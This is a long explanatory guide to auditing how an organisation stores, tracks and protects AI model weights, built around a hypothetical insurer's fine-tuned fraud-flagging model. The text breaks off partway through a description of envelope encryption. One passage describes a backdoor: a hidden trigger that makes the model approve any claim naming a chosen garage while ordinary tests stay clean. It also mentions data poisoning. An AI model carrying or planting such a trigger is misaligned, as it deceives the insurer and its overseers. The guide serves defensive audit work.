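# Internal audit of stored AI model weights: storage, access, tamper detection and output integrity

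## What model weights are and what an internal auditor is asked to verify

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. A language model converts the text it receives into numbers and combines these with its weights through many layers of multiplication and addition to produce a score for every word or word fragment that could come next. The weights therefore determine what the model answers. A large model has billions of them, and its owner keeps them as files, which anyone with the right permissions can read, copy, overwrite or delete. An organisation that depends on such a model needs to be able to show that nobody has copied or altered the weights without authority. Internal audit checks whether the evidence supports that claim.

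A small edit to a weights file can change what the model calculates. Suppose one unit in the model takes two inputs, 1 and 2, multiplies them by the weights 0.5 and −0.25, and adds the products and a constant of 0.1, called a bias. (RAND (2024), a US research organisation that studied how to protect advanced models from theft, counts biases among the weights.) The result is 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.1. If the −0.25 is changed to 0.25, the result is 1.1. The usual storage formats use a single bit for a number's sign, so this edit changes one bit of the file.

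Model weights are practical to audit. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts weights, which an owner can gather on a few servers and isolate, with the know-how behind a model, which is spread across code, chat messages and people's heads.

Weights are one part of the model artefact, which is everything a machine needs to run the model. The artefact also includes the computation graph (the list of operations to perform), the tokenizer (the table that cuts text into fragments), the configuration, and any adapters (small sets of extra weights applied on top of the main ones). If someone swaps two entries in the tokenizer's table, the model receives the wrong input even though its weights are unchanged, so an auditor who checks only the weight files will miss the swap.

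A hypothetical insurer uses a language model to read claims and flag those that a human should investigate for fraud. The insurer started with an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on its own past claims. The model has 70 billion weights at 2 bytes each, or 140 GB, which the insurer stores in 28 files of 5 GB each.

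### One model from training to deletion

During fine-tuning, the software periodically saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the current weights. Checkpoints let engineers resume after a crash or return to an earlier state if the training goes wrong. Suppose the insurer's run leaves five checkpoints. The engineers compare them, choose one, package it with its tokenizer and configuration, and enter it in the registry, a catalogue that records each model version, where its files are stored and who approved it.

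The serving system (the machines and software that answer requests) then fetches the approved version. Each of the insurer's two serving machines keeps a copy on its own disk and loads it into its processors' memory. A nightly job writes another copy to a backup site. Some months later a newer version replaces this one, and someone has to delete the old one.

Counting only the weights, this small operation has nine copies on disk, totaling 1,260 GB: five checkpoints, one copy in the registry's storage, two on the serving machines and one backup. That excludes any copies an engineer put on a workstation for debugging. Most staff would probably say the model is in the registry, but a checkpoint that narrowly missed approval would be almost as useful to a thief. Deletion is a common source of inventory errors, because removing a registry entry does not necessarily delete the files, and backups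 remain until they expire.

An internal auditor can adapt the walkthrough used in financial audits. The PCAOB, which regulates company auditors in the US, describes it in *AS 2201*, its standard for examining controls over financial reporting. The auditor follows one transaction from its origin to the books, using the same documents and systems as the staff, and questions people at each important step. With weights, the auditor can follow one model version from the training run to the last deleted backup. Any copy found along the way that is missing from the inventory is itself an audit finding.

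### Copying, alteration and loss

Copying model weights is a loss of confidentiality that nobody can undo. A company can change a stolen password so that it stops working, but it cannot disable stolen weights. The thief can run them on machines outside the owner's monitoring and make any number of further copies, and retraining the original model does not affect the stolen one. According to RAND, a thief who has the weights needs only the computing power to run the model and the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal. In 2024, RAND put the cost of that computing power at under half a US cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), compared with reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The prices are dated, but they show how much less it costs to run a stolen model than to train one. Citing press reports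 about models from Meta and Mistral, RAND also counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which a leading model of its day leaked irreversibly.

RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of a model that its developer has already published, so the insurer has nothing to protect in the base model as downloaded. Only what the fine-tuning added is private. SecurityWeek's *AI Weights*, an article based on an interview with two of the RAND authors, describes a case close to the insurer's, in which a criminal who steals the weights of a fraud-detection model can study how it catches fraud and how to get round it. With a private copy, a fraudster could try thousands of invented claims until one passed, and the insurer would see none of the attempts. This would be a real commercial harm, but the insurer does not have to plan against the same attackers as the developer of a frontier model.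 RAND's five security levels for weights allow for this difference because each is defined by the attacker it should withstand.

The insurer's model is also smaller than the ones RAND assumes, which take up terabytes, making unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent. At one gigabit per second, the insurer's 140 GB could be copied off the network in about 19 minutes, and it fits on a portable drive. If the insurer had trained an adapter and left the base model unchanged, the private part could be smaller than a gigabyte.

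Alteration is a loss of integrity, meaning that the weights in use are no longer the ones that somebody approved. RAND calls protecting integrity important but leaves it outside its study, so an organisation that meets RAND's benchmarks has shown little about whether its weights have been tampered with. The public origin of the base model doesn't rule out tampering either, because someone could have altered the files before the insurer downloaded them.

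An altered file can look just like the original. Its name and size stay the same, because overwriting one 2-byte number with another doesn't change the file's length. The model still loads and answers in fluent sentences. No one can spot the wrong values by reading through 70 billion numbers, and the only way to tell what a given weight should be is to compare it with a trusted copy.

Testing a model's answers can fail to reveal that its weights have been tampered with. A saboteur could train the insurer's model a little further so that it approves any claim that mentions one particular repair garage. This is a backdoor, behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The extra training may change a great many weights by tiny amounts while leaving the answers to other claims roughly the same. A test on 5,000 old claims, none of which mentions the garage, would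 then probably show nothing unusual. The way the files work makes such tampering possible, but it is unclear how often it happens in practice. SecurityWeek also warns that attackers may manipulate weights without stealing them, though it cites no incident.

Auditors need different evidence to detect copying and alteration, and those who treat "the weights are secure" as one claim tend to collect evidence for only half of it. Comparing a file with the trusted version will expose an alteration, but copying leaves the file unchanged. SecurityWeek likewise notes that skilled intruders can take the weights and leave the original exactly as it was. Today's files could therefore match last year's perfectly even if someone stole the weights in between. To assess copying, the auditor has to examine who could read the files, what they did, and what data left the network.

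The remaining harm is loss of the files, a failure of availability. Staff usually notice quickly because the serving system has nothing to load, but a missing backup can go unnoticed until someone needs it. Without a backup, the insurer could retrain the model if the developer still offers the base model and the insurer has kept its training data and settings. The new weights would probably differ slightly from the old ones, and the insurer would have to test and approve them again. Each extra backup also increases the risk to confidentiality, because it is another place from which someone could copy the weights.

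### Digest, signature and encryption

A digest, or hash, is a short value of fixed length that software computes from a file. With SHA-256, a common method, it is 32 bytes long whether the file is one page of text or 5 GB of weights. The same file always gives the same digest, changing a single bit gives a different one, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same digest. The insurer can compute digests for its 28 weight files, the tokenizer, the configuration and the other parts of the artefact, and record them in a list called a manifest. Anyone can later recompute the digests and compare them with the manifest. This check is only as reliable as the manifest, because an intruder who can overwrite both the weights and the manifest can make them match.

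A signature closes part of that gap. The person who approves a release computes it from the manifest using a private key, which nobody else should hold. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that someone with the private key signed exactly this list. The signature cannot show whether the approver examined the model before signing, or whether a colleague had borrowed her key.

Encryption scrambles a file so that it cannot be read without the key. This protects the weights if someone steals a disk or intercepts a transfer. It does not prevent someone from deleting the file, and it does not protect the weights from anyone who has the key or can get the serving system to decrypt them. The serving system normally has to decrypt the weights before it can calculate with them.

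### What internal audit is

The engineers who run these controls are badly placed to vouch for them. The *Glossary Comparison* (2024) from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), which sets the profession's standards, defines internal auditing as an "independent, objective assurance and advisory service". It defines a control as any action that management or others take to manage risk. Criteria are specifications of the desired state, and a finding is a gap between the criteria and what the auditor observes.

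An auditor cannot verify that "the weights are secure" until someone writes down what that requires. For example, a criterion could be that only the release team can write to the registry's storage. If the account that runs the nightly backup can also write there, that is a finding, even if nobody has ever misused the account.

The IIA defines independence as freedom from conditions that may impair the audit function's ability to work without bias. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) says that at an AI developer this requires auditors who report directly to the board and are separate from the product and safety teams. It also warns that someone who audits a control he recently helped to design may compromise the function's independence unless a cooling-off period has passed. This problem is likely to arise at the insurer,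 where perhaps two people in the audit department understand machine learning. The auditor who advised on the design of the registry last spring should not audit it this autumn, even though he is the obvious choice.

Gomez and colleagues class weight protection as part of "system-level audits", which examine the technical and organisational surroundings of a model. They argue that established IT audit skills transfer well to this work, so an ordinary company need not hire researchers to begin, but that such audits cannot measure the risk in the model itself. An insurer's weights may match the approved version bit for bit even if the model judges claims badly and already did so when it was approved.

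Internal auditors may give reasonable or limited assurance, depending, according to the IIA, on the nature, timing and extent of their procedures. Reasonable assurance provides more confidence than limited assurance, but not certainty.

### Design and operating effectiveness

A control can fail in design or in operation. Its design is ineffective if the control cannot meet its objective even when everyone follows it. A well-designed control is not operating effectively if people skip it, switch it off or apply it only on some days. The PCAOB has auditors test design by asking whether the control would meet its objective if competent people with the proper authority operated it as prescribed. They test operation by asking whether the control works as designed and whether the person performing it has that authority and competence.

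GAO's *Federal Information System Controls Audit Manual*, the 2024 handbook of the audit office of the US Congress, adds a step between the two, which is to check that the control exists and that the organisation has put it into operation. To judge operating effectiveness, the auditor considers whether the organisation applied the control at the relevant times during the audit period, how consistently, and by whom or by what means, so seeing the control work on the day of a visit is not enough.

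Suppose the insurer has this control: the serving system refuses to load any file whose digest is missing from a signed manifest. To test the design, the auditor asks who can sign. If the engineer who can overwrite the weights can also sign a new manifest, the control will never stop that engineer, however reliably it runs. If the two powers are separate, the auditor turns to operation, and here the kinds of evidence differ in strength. PCAOB ranks them from weakest to strongest:

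- **Inquiry.** An engineer explains that the check is always on. PCAOB does not accept inquiry alone as sufficient.
- **Observation.** The auditor watches the system load a model and perform the check.
- **Inspection.** The auditor reads the configuration, its change history and the records of every load during the year.
- **Re-performance.** In a test environment the auditor changes one byte in a copy of a weight file and tries to load it.

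The PCAOB wrote the ranking for external audits of financial reporting, but nothing in it is specific to money, so it also applies to weights. The auditor still needs judgement in using it. Re-performance gives the best evidence that the check can reject a bad file, but it takes place on one afternoon in a test environment, so the auditor also needs to inspect the year's records.

Failure to follow written security policies is an old problem. Gomez and colleagues cite the 2017 breach at the credit bureau Equifax, where investigators found that the company had documented risk registers and incident-handling policies but had not patched known vulnerabilities, which attackers then exploited. An auditor who read only the policies would have found little to report.

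Sometimes a control has no occasion to operate. If the insurer never restored its model from backup during the year, there are no records for testing the rule that two people must approve a restore. GAO expects the auditor to corroborate that the occasion never arose, for instance by checking the backup system's log, before setting the test aside.

### How much a clean sample proves

Some controls leave thousands of records a year, and an auditor who cannot examine them all draws a sample. Suppose that a control fails in a share p of cases. The chance that n randomly drawn cases all turn out clean is then (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the largest failure rate that a clean sample leaves plausible:

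95% upper bound on the failure rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 25 items with no failures, the bound is 11.3%. For 59 it is about 5%, and for 300 about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of items gives nearly the same answer and is easier to do mentally. If the true failure rate were higher than the bound, a sample with no failures would occur less than one time in twenty. The bound does not estimate how often the control failed, which may well be never. The formula applies only when the sample has no failures. With one failure in 25 items, the bound rises to 17.6%.

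Suppose staff logged in 1,000 times last year to the storage account that holds the insurer's weights. The auditor picks 59 log-ins at random and finds an approved reason for each. Nearly 50 of the 1,000 could still lack one. This is often tolerable in accounting, where the PCAOB accepts that a control can be effective despite some deviations. The auditor has reason to be stricter with weights, because a thief needs only one such session. Sampling can estimate an upper limit on the failure rate, but it is poorly suited to finding a single event.

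Auditors often do not need to sample digital records. GAO notes that automated tools can test every item in a population. At 1 GB per second, a machine can compute digests for all 28 of the insurer's weight files (140 GB) in under two and a half minutes, whereas an auditor who checked five files at random would miss a single altered file 82% of the time.

The formula also assumes that the sample comes from a complete list. GAO requires the auditor to test this, for example by verifying the settings that staff used to extract the list. If the storage team supplies a list of log-ins that omits automated accounts, even 300 clean items provide no evidence about those accounts. The calculation also requires random selection, not selection by the auditor's judgement. And the auditor has to be able to recognise a failure, because a forged approval that looks genuine will be counted as clean.

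For controls that operate rarely, GAO suggests small samples: two out of four for a quarterly control, two to four out of 12 for a monthly one, and five to nine out of 52 for a weekly one. It also expects other evidence, which is needed because a small sample can miss many failures. If an auditor tests nine weeks drawn at random from 52 and finds no failures, it is still possible, at the same 5% cut-off, that nobody performed the control in 13 of the 52 weeks. If the insurer released four model versions in the year, it is better for the auditor to examine all four.

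## Published control frameworks and the expert judgement behind them

The company's own policy is the obvious source of audit criteria, but it can omit risks its writers didn't think of. Auditors can check it for gaps by comparing it with published frameworks. For model weights, these frameworks rest mostly on what security specialists believe about attackers, because the public record of stolen weights is too short to learn much from.

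### How RAND derived its five levels

In its 2024 report, RAND worked from attacks to controls. Its researchers interviewed 32 people, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies and most of the others from government security, the security industry and independent AI research. The work had four steps:

1. The researchers defined five classes of attacker, from hobbyists to the best-funded state operations. Each class can do everything that the class below it can.
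2. They collected 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights. These include cracking passwords, bribing an employee and, at the far end, a military takeover of the building. A vector made the list if it had worked in a real attack, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for cases that are not public.
3. The experts estimated on a scale of 1 to 5 how likely a single operation by each class of attacker would be to succeed with each vector. They assumed that the victim was an average technology company with only basic protection.
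4. The researchers sorted protective measures into five security levels. A measure generally belongs to the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 for the attack it counters. Further rounds with the experts then adjusted the lists.

RAND (2024) gave an example of these estimates when it announced the study. An amateur might have a less than 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a model's machine learning software, while the most capable state would have a more than 80% chance. If "less than 20%" corresponds to a score of 1, as a five-point scale suggests, SL1 doesn't require measures against this attack, and the first level whose attackers score higher would introduce them.

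| Level | Attacker it should withstand | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Access control, an access log, encryption where practical |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, keys in a key management system, monitoring of copies |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Approval by more than one person, interfaces that hinder copying, two independent layers of security |
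| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights stored on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

Each level also includes everything in the levels below it. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

### What the estimates can establish

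The scores are informed opinions about probability. RAND describes each as a rough centre of what the experts thought, and it discarded opinions that contradicted documented attacks. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to focus on estimates they thought were wrong. An expert's silence about a score could therefore mean either agreement or limited knowledge of that kind of attack.

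The experts largely agreed about weaker attackers and about what SL1 and SL2 should contain. At SL3 they argued over details. They disagreed much more deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some believed that the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, and others that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Even where they agreed on the list of measures, they disagreed about which ones contribute most to security. An auditor can therefore be fairly firm about a missing SL2 measure, but should hear a security team's reasons for leaving out an SL4 measure, because the team may have a respectable argument.

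One problem with the upper levels is that outsiders can't check the experts' claims. Many of the national security specialists told RAND that the vast majority of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public, which may well be true. RAND also warns that its assessments may underestimate the threat, since capable attackers probably have methods the experts have never seen.

Each score refers to a single operation, so it is not the overall chance of losing the weights. An organisation may face many operations. If 20 attackers try independently and each has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. However, an attack succeeds in RAND's sense if it only brings the attacker closer to the weights, and a complete theft may need several such successes in a row. The scores also assume a victim with SL1 protection, so they do not estimate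 how often thieves would defeat a company that has reached SL3.

Because the SL2 list reflects expert judgement, it is reasonable to expect a company to have the controls on it, and management should be able to explain why any are missing. Having every control doesn't prove that the weights are safe, and RAND says the benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A finding is more useful if it describes the attack left open ("an engineer could copy the weights to a laptop and no record would exist") than if it only reports that the company failed SL2.

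### SL3 and SL5 as lists of controls

RAND has since expanded SL3 into something closer to an audit checklist. *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published on 25 August 2026, proposes 262 controls against organised cybercrime and insider threats. The researchers adapted them from SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible. RAND intends organisations to be able to introduce the controls in stages within six to 12 months.

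That timetable is a design goal, so an auditor shouldn't treat it as evidence of how long the work takes. It still affects what an annual audit can conclude. If a company starts in January and a control goes live in September, the auditor can examine the control's design for the year but its operation for only four months. The auditor should state this limit in the opinion, because a thief could have copied the weights before September.

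*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out requirements for the highest level. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues wrote it on behalf of the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security staff from AI developers. They plan against an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The group wants developers to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch to it within six months of deciding to, so the March 2026 version concentrates on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, specialised hardware and vetted staff.

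A web copy of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), updated on 4 June but apparently not hosted on the task force's own site, puts the number of controls at 43. The draft lists what SL5 adds to or changes in existing high-security requirements, and Thiergart and colleagues state that most of the controls in those requirements are also necessary. SL5 therefore doesn't need fewer controls than SL3, and an auditor who had checked all 43 would still have most of the work to do.

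Unlike the 2024 levels, the SL5 draft covers integrity and availability as well as theft. Thiergart and colleagues include the risk that an attacker poisons the data going into a model, and they admit that detecting such data robustly is still an open research problem. Staff can therefore screen data exactly as the standard requires and still let a poisoned file through.

### Frameworks for AI systems in general

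NIST is working on its own guidance, but it isn't ready to audit against. In its project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, NIST plans to produce overlays, which are selections from the catalogue adapted to a particular use. They would cover five uses, including predictive AI, generative AI and the work of AI developers. NIST renamed the project from COSAiS to COSIS on 20 October 2026, after an executive order directed US agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Documents issued earlier keep the old name, so an auditor may need to search for both.

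In an annotated outline from January, NIST (2026) planned to publish the first drafts by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026 (April to June) and to finish the series in 2027 if resources allow. In October the project page still offered only that outline and a concept paper from 2025, but the outline is a useful preview. NIST proposes controls for preventing data from leaving the network, checking the integrity of software and information, and recording where components came from. These would address both copying and alteration. The outline is written for organisations that already have NIST's standard controls for systems of moderate impact, so a company that implemented only the overlay would lack those basic controls.

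MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government, tried to fill the gap earlier with *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025). *SAFE-AI* matches threats to AI systems with controls from the NIST catalogue and supplies interview questions for assessors. It divides a system into its environment, software platform, model and data, because the same control may need a different test in each. For example, access control on the insurer's storage account does not protect a copy of the weights in a serving machine's memory. It also discusses residual risk, which is the risk that remains once the controls are in place.

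The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) are more immediately usable because they list audit steps under each control. The alliance, an industry body, released them on 22 June as part of its AI Controls Matrix. The matrix has 18 domains, according to the companion *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026). These cover much more than weights, so an auditor with a narrow brief will need to select from them. The insurer also only partly fits the alliance's definition of a model provider, because it fine-tunes a model but does not distribute it.

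For technical requirements, the auditor can turn to OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)*. OWASP is a volunteer community best known for its work on web security. Its standard has 191 requirements in 12 chapters, including chapters on access control, the model supply chain, and logging. OWASP wrote each requirement to be testable and deliberately left governance to other frameworks. A separate wiki lists suggested audit steps and evidence for every requirement.

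| Framework | Status in October 2026 | Use as audit criteria |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, SL1 to SL5 | Published report, 2024 | Choosing which attackers to plan for |
| RAND, SL3 controls | Published report, August 2026 | Detailed criteria against organised crime and insiders |
| Thiergart and colleagues, SL5 | Preliminary draft, version 0.1 | Long-term planning at frontier developers |
| NIST, control overlays | Concept paper and outline only | Preview of future criteria |
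| Cloud Security Alliance, AI Controls Matrix guidelines | Released, version 1.1 | Audit steps, including for governance |
| Kressel and colleagues, SAFE-AI | Published paper, not government policy | Interview questions and threats to consider |
| OWASP, AISVS | Stable release, version 1.0 | Testable technical requirements |

Four of the seven frameworks draw directly on SP 800-53: RAND's SL3 controls, the SL5 draft, NIST's overlays and SAFE-AI. An auditor can therefore test a control such as least privilege (giving people only the access they need) once and use the evidence under several frameworks. But their agreement should carry less weight because they share a source. If SP 800-53 lacks a control that AI systems need, all four could easily lack it too.

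### Legal duties and developers' own commitments

The law may add criteria that management cannot drop. The Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to identify the laws, standards and contracts that apply, and gives the EU AI Act as an example. Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The listed uses include risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. The insurer's model flags suspicious claims, which is not a listed use, so it is probably outside the high-risk rules, though the insurer's lawyers would need to confirm this.

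Article 55 of the Act applies to developers of the most capable general-purpose models and requires adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for these developers to show that they comply. Those who sign its safety and security chapter commit to defining which attackers their security should withstand, including non-state outside groups and insiders. SL3 is meant to withstand a similar set of attackers.

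In the US, California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that covers, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer. The framework must also address the use of outside assessors, but the law does not require an independent audit of the weights. New York's RAISE Act, which also applies to frontier developers, takes effect on 1 January 2027. An insurer that fine-tunes an open model of 70 billion weights is very unlikely to count as a frontier developer under either law.

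Internal auditors can also use their company's public promises as criteria. RAND points to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in which the companies tie stronger safeguards to more capable models. RAND observed in 2024 that such policies often named the attackers to withstand but did not yet set out concrete security measures. An auditor can fill this gap with the controls for the matching security level, provided management agrees in advance that these are a fair reading of the promise.

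The auditor also has to use the version of the policy that was in force at the time. Anthropic's rewritten policy took effect on 24 February 2026, so an audit of that calendar year has to cover two sets of commitments. A company can loosen a promise that has become inconvenient, and an auditor who reads only the latest text would miss the change. The board should hear about any commitment weakened during the year, even if the company complied with both versions.

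### Choosing a level for the insurer

Management should choose the level and record its reasons, so that the auditor, who can still challenge the choice, stays independent. A challenge can start by asking who would want the weights. For the insurer, the likely thieves are a fraud ring, an employee paid by one, and a criminal who breaks in for another reason and takes whatever looks valuable. A foreign intelligence service seems unlikely to make this model a priority.

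SL2 looks like the natural fit, since it should stop most opportunistic professionals, but RAND leaves insiders out of the SL2 threat model while calling them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A few of the insurer's engineers can read the fine-tuned weights as part of their jobs, and any of them could sell a copy. SL3 covers this risk, but it also covers crime syndicates, and the full set of controls may cost more than the insurer stands to lose.

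A rough calculation helps, even with invented figures. Suppose that a theft would cost the insurer $3 million in extra fraud before it could replace the model:

| Option | Chance of theft per year | Expected loss per year | Extra cost of controls per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL2 only | 5% | $150,000 | – |
| SL2 plus SL3's insider controls | 3% | $90,000 | $50,000 |
| All of SL3 | 1% | $30,000 | $1,500,000 |

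Adding the insider controls saves $60,000 a year for $50,000, which is barely worthwhile, and slightly different guesses could reverse that conclusion. The case against full SL3 is much more robust, because even if it prevented every theft, it would save only another $90,000 for an additional $1.45 million. On the figures in the table, full SL3 would be worth the extra money only if a theft cost more than $72.5 million.

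The loss could be larger than the insurer first assumes. Kressel and colleagues argue that if a model changes after exposure to sensitive information, its owner must treat the model as sensitive too, because someone may be able to extract the information with the right prompts. The insurer fine-tuned its model on past claims, some of which may contain medical details. If tests showed that the model could reproduce those details, theft of the weights would also leak customer data, and management should redo the calculation with that cost included. The insurer could also reduce this risk by removing names and medical details from the training data before the next fine-tuning run.

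None of these options deals properly with tampering, and a backdoor like the one for the repair garage might cost the insurer more than a stolen copy would. The insurer needs separate criteria for integrity, which OWASP's standard can supply. OWASP recommends the second of its three levels for systems that process personal data or make consequential decisions, such as the claims model, but the third for regulated industries, such as insurance. Either level could be defensible, so the auditor checks that somebody with authority made the choice and recorded the reason.

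On these assumptions, a sensible set of criteria would be all of SL2, the SL3 measures aimed at insiders, and OWASP's integrity requirements at the level management has chosen. Meeting these criteria would not entitle the insurer to claim SL3, and telling customers or its regulator that it had reached SL3 would itself be an audit finding.

### Whether levels reward paperwork

A system of levels can encourage a company to collect documents when it ought to be fixing weaknesses. Staff may write policies, get them signed and announce the company's level while an engineer's forgotten copy of the weights sits on an old workstation. Even a perfectly enforced policy protects only against what its writers anticipated. RAND accepts part of this objection, warning that an overly prescriptive framework may draw attention away from an organisation's particular needs.

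How far a control framework rewards paperwork depends a good deal on which steps the auditor performs. The first control in the Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines has the auditor confirm that assurance policies exist, that leadership has signed them and that staff have had training. A company could pass all of these checks without making any weight file safer. Another step has the auditor compare the list of models with training logs and deployment systems, which could reveal a model that nobody had declared.

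The main reply is that auditors can test controls in operation, for example by searching the workstations for copies. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven US security compliance regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They found four elements critical, namely leadership, clear requirements, verification (for example through audits) and enforcement. Where any of these was weak, compliance was less widespread and gaps in security measures were more frequent. This is some evidence that verification helps to get controls adopted. It is weaker evidence that the controls stop attackers, because a regime can achieve high compliance with the wrong requirements.

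Operational testing therefore addresses the complaint about unused policies better than the complaint about incomplete ones. A company that operates 95% of RAND's 262 SL3 controls is still missing 13, and a thief may need only one of those gaps. RAND similarly notes that spending more on defences against hacking does not make up for a door that anyone can walk through. An overall compliance percentage does not show which gaps remain, so the audit committee would learn more from a list of the missing controls and the attacks that each leaves open.

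Someone has to try to take the weights to find weaknesses that no list anticipated. RAND includes advanced red-teaming (hiring skilled people to attack the system) at SL3, and repeated attempts to extract the weights at SL4. The insurer doesn't need a permanent team. It could pay a tester for a week, give her an ordinary engineer's account and a 140 GB dummy file, and see whether she can get the file out of the building. If she gets it out on the first afternoon, the insurer has a serious problem even if every policy is signed and up to date. Failure would not show that the weights are secure, because another tester with more time might still succeed.

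## Where the weights are stored, and how copies and keys are protected

An auditor has to find the copies of the weights before testing how well the company protects them. The insurer's registry storage encrypts every file, only the release team can write to it, and each entry lists an approver, but these controls don't protect the copy that an engineer made on a workstation last spring.

### Finding every copy

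A useful inventory lists the location, version, owner and deletion deadline of each copy of the weights. Published guidance differs on how much the inventory should cover. *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND guide to safeguards for each phase of an AI system's life, recommends a central inventory for production models. At the insurer, this would cover the copies in the registry and on the serving machines but probably none of the five checkpoints. The Cloud Security Alliance has auditors check that the inventory of sensitive model artefacts and intermediate data is complete across all development environments. This wider scope suits weights better because it includes the checkpoints.

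An inventory lists only what its keeper knows about, so the auditor needs records that someone else produced. Besides training-job logs and deployment records, the alliance suggests logs of who read the training data. If a job read the insurer's past claims for 30 hours and no model appeared in the registry afterwards, the auditor should ask what happened to the result.

The auditor also needs a full list of places to search. Cloud invoices are good for this because they include every storage account the company pays for, even one the IT department has forgotten. They won't reveal individual copies, though, because a 140 GB copy adds only $2.80 to the monthly bill at an assumed price of 2 cents per gigabyte per month.

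In each place, the auditor can search by digest, which finds exact copies even if someone has renamed them. A compressed version has different digests, so it is also worth listing all files over, say, 100 MB and investigating any that nobody can explain. On the serving machines, the auditor lists the files the software has loaded and traces them to their locations on disk. Snapshots, which are copies of a whole disk at one moment, need a separate search because they usually don't appear in a file listing.

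Suppose the inventory for the insurer's current version lists the nine copies described earlier. The search finds 17:

| Where the auditor looks | Copies in the inventory | Copies found | Unregistered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training storage | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| Registry storage | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Serving machines | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Developers' machines | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Disk snapshots | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Backups | 1 | 2 | 1 |
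| Total | 9 | 17 | 8 |

According to the training-job records, the software saved eight checkpoints, five in the run that produced the model and three in an earlier run that crashed. Only seven are in storage, and nobody recorded deleting the eighth. A search of storage alone would have found the seven files but not shown that one was missing.

The search is also limited to places that the company controls. It can't find a copy on someone's own portable drive, or one that a thief has already taken away. Within those limits, the auditor ends up with this list of unregistered copies:

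- two checkpoints from the crashed run, in training storage
- a compressed version that an engineer made to try on cheaper hardware, in the registry's storage but without a registry entry
- a copy on a test server that a contractor set up in March
- a copy on a workstation, which an engineer used for debugging
- two snapshots of the serving machines' disks, which the IT department took before a software update
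- a backup of that workstation, which the company's general backup software made automatically

Management then has to either register and protect each copy or delete it. Before anyone wipes the workstation, the auditor should secure its records of who opened the files, since wiping may destroy them.

### Adapters, merged models and compressed versions

Some files that contain the insurer's private training may be adapters, which are much smaller than the 28 registered files. In a common method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the software leaves a table of d × d weights unchanged and trains two narrow tables, of d × r and r × d, whose product it adds to the original. The adapter then holds 2dr numbers, compared with d² in the original table. For d = 8,192 and r = 16, the adapter holds 262,144 numbers and the original table holds 67,108,864, which is 256 times as many. At the same ratio,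 an adapter for the insurer's whole model would take up about 0.55 GB, and someone could copy it out of the network in under five seconds at one gigabit per second. Anyone can download the base model, so a thief who has the adapter effectively has the fine-tuned model.

An engineer can also merge the adapter into the base weights and save the result. The merged model is as large as the public base model and may well have the same name, so an auditor could easily mistake it for a public download. The auditor can compare its digests with those of the base model developer's files and, if they differ, treat the model as private until someone explains the difference.

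Quantisation compresses a model by storing each weight in fewer bits. At 4 bits instead of 16, the insurer's model shrinks from 140 GB to about 35 GB. The compressed copy is usually only a little less accurate, so it would be nearly as useful to a fraudster. In distillation, engineers train a smaller model to imitate the large one's answers, and the new model's weights contain some of the same private knowledge.

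The Cloud Security Alliance includes quantised and distilled variants in the baseline that a company should keep under change control. It also has auditors check that model artefacts inherit the classification of the data used to train them. If the insurer's claims data is confidential, an adapter trained on it is confidential too, even if it is labelled "test", and needs the same encryption and deletion date as the main model.

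### How encryption at rest works

Storage services commonly protect large files with two keys, an arrangement called envelope encryption. AWS's *Cryptographic primitives*, part of the documentation from Amazon's cloud business, sets out the two operations. A data key encrypts the file, and a longer-lived master key encrypts the data key:

encrypted file = Encrypt(data key, file)

encrypted data key = Encrypt(master key, data key)

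The service stores the two results together. When the insurer's serving system loads the model, a typical sequence is:

1. The serving system requests a weight file from storage.
2. The storage service sends the encrypted data key to the key-management service.
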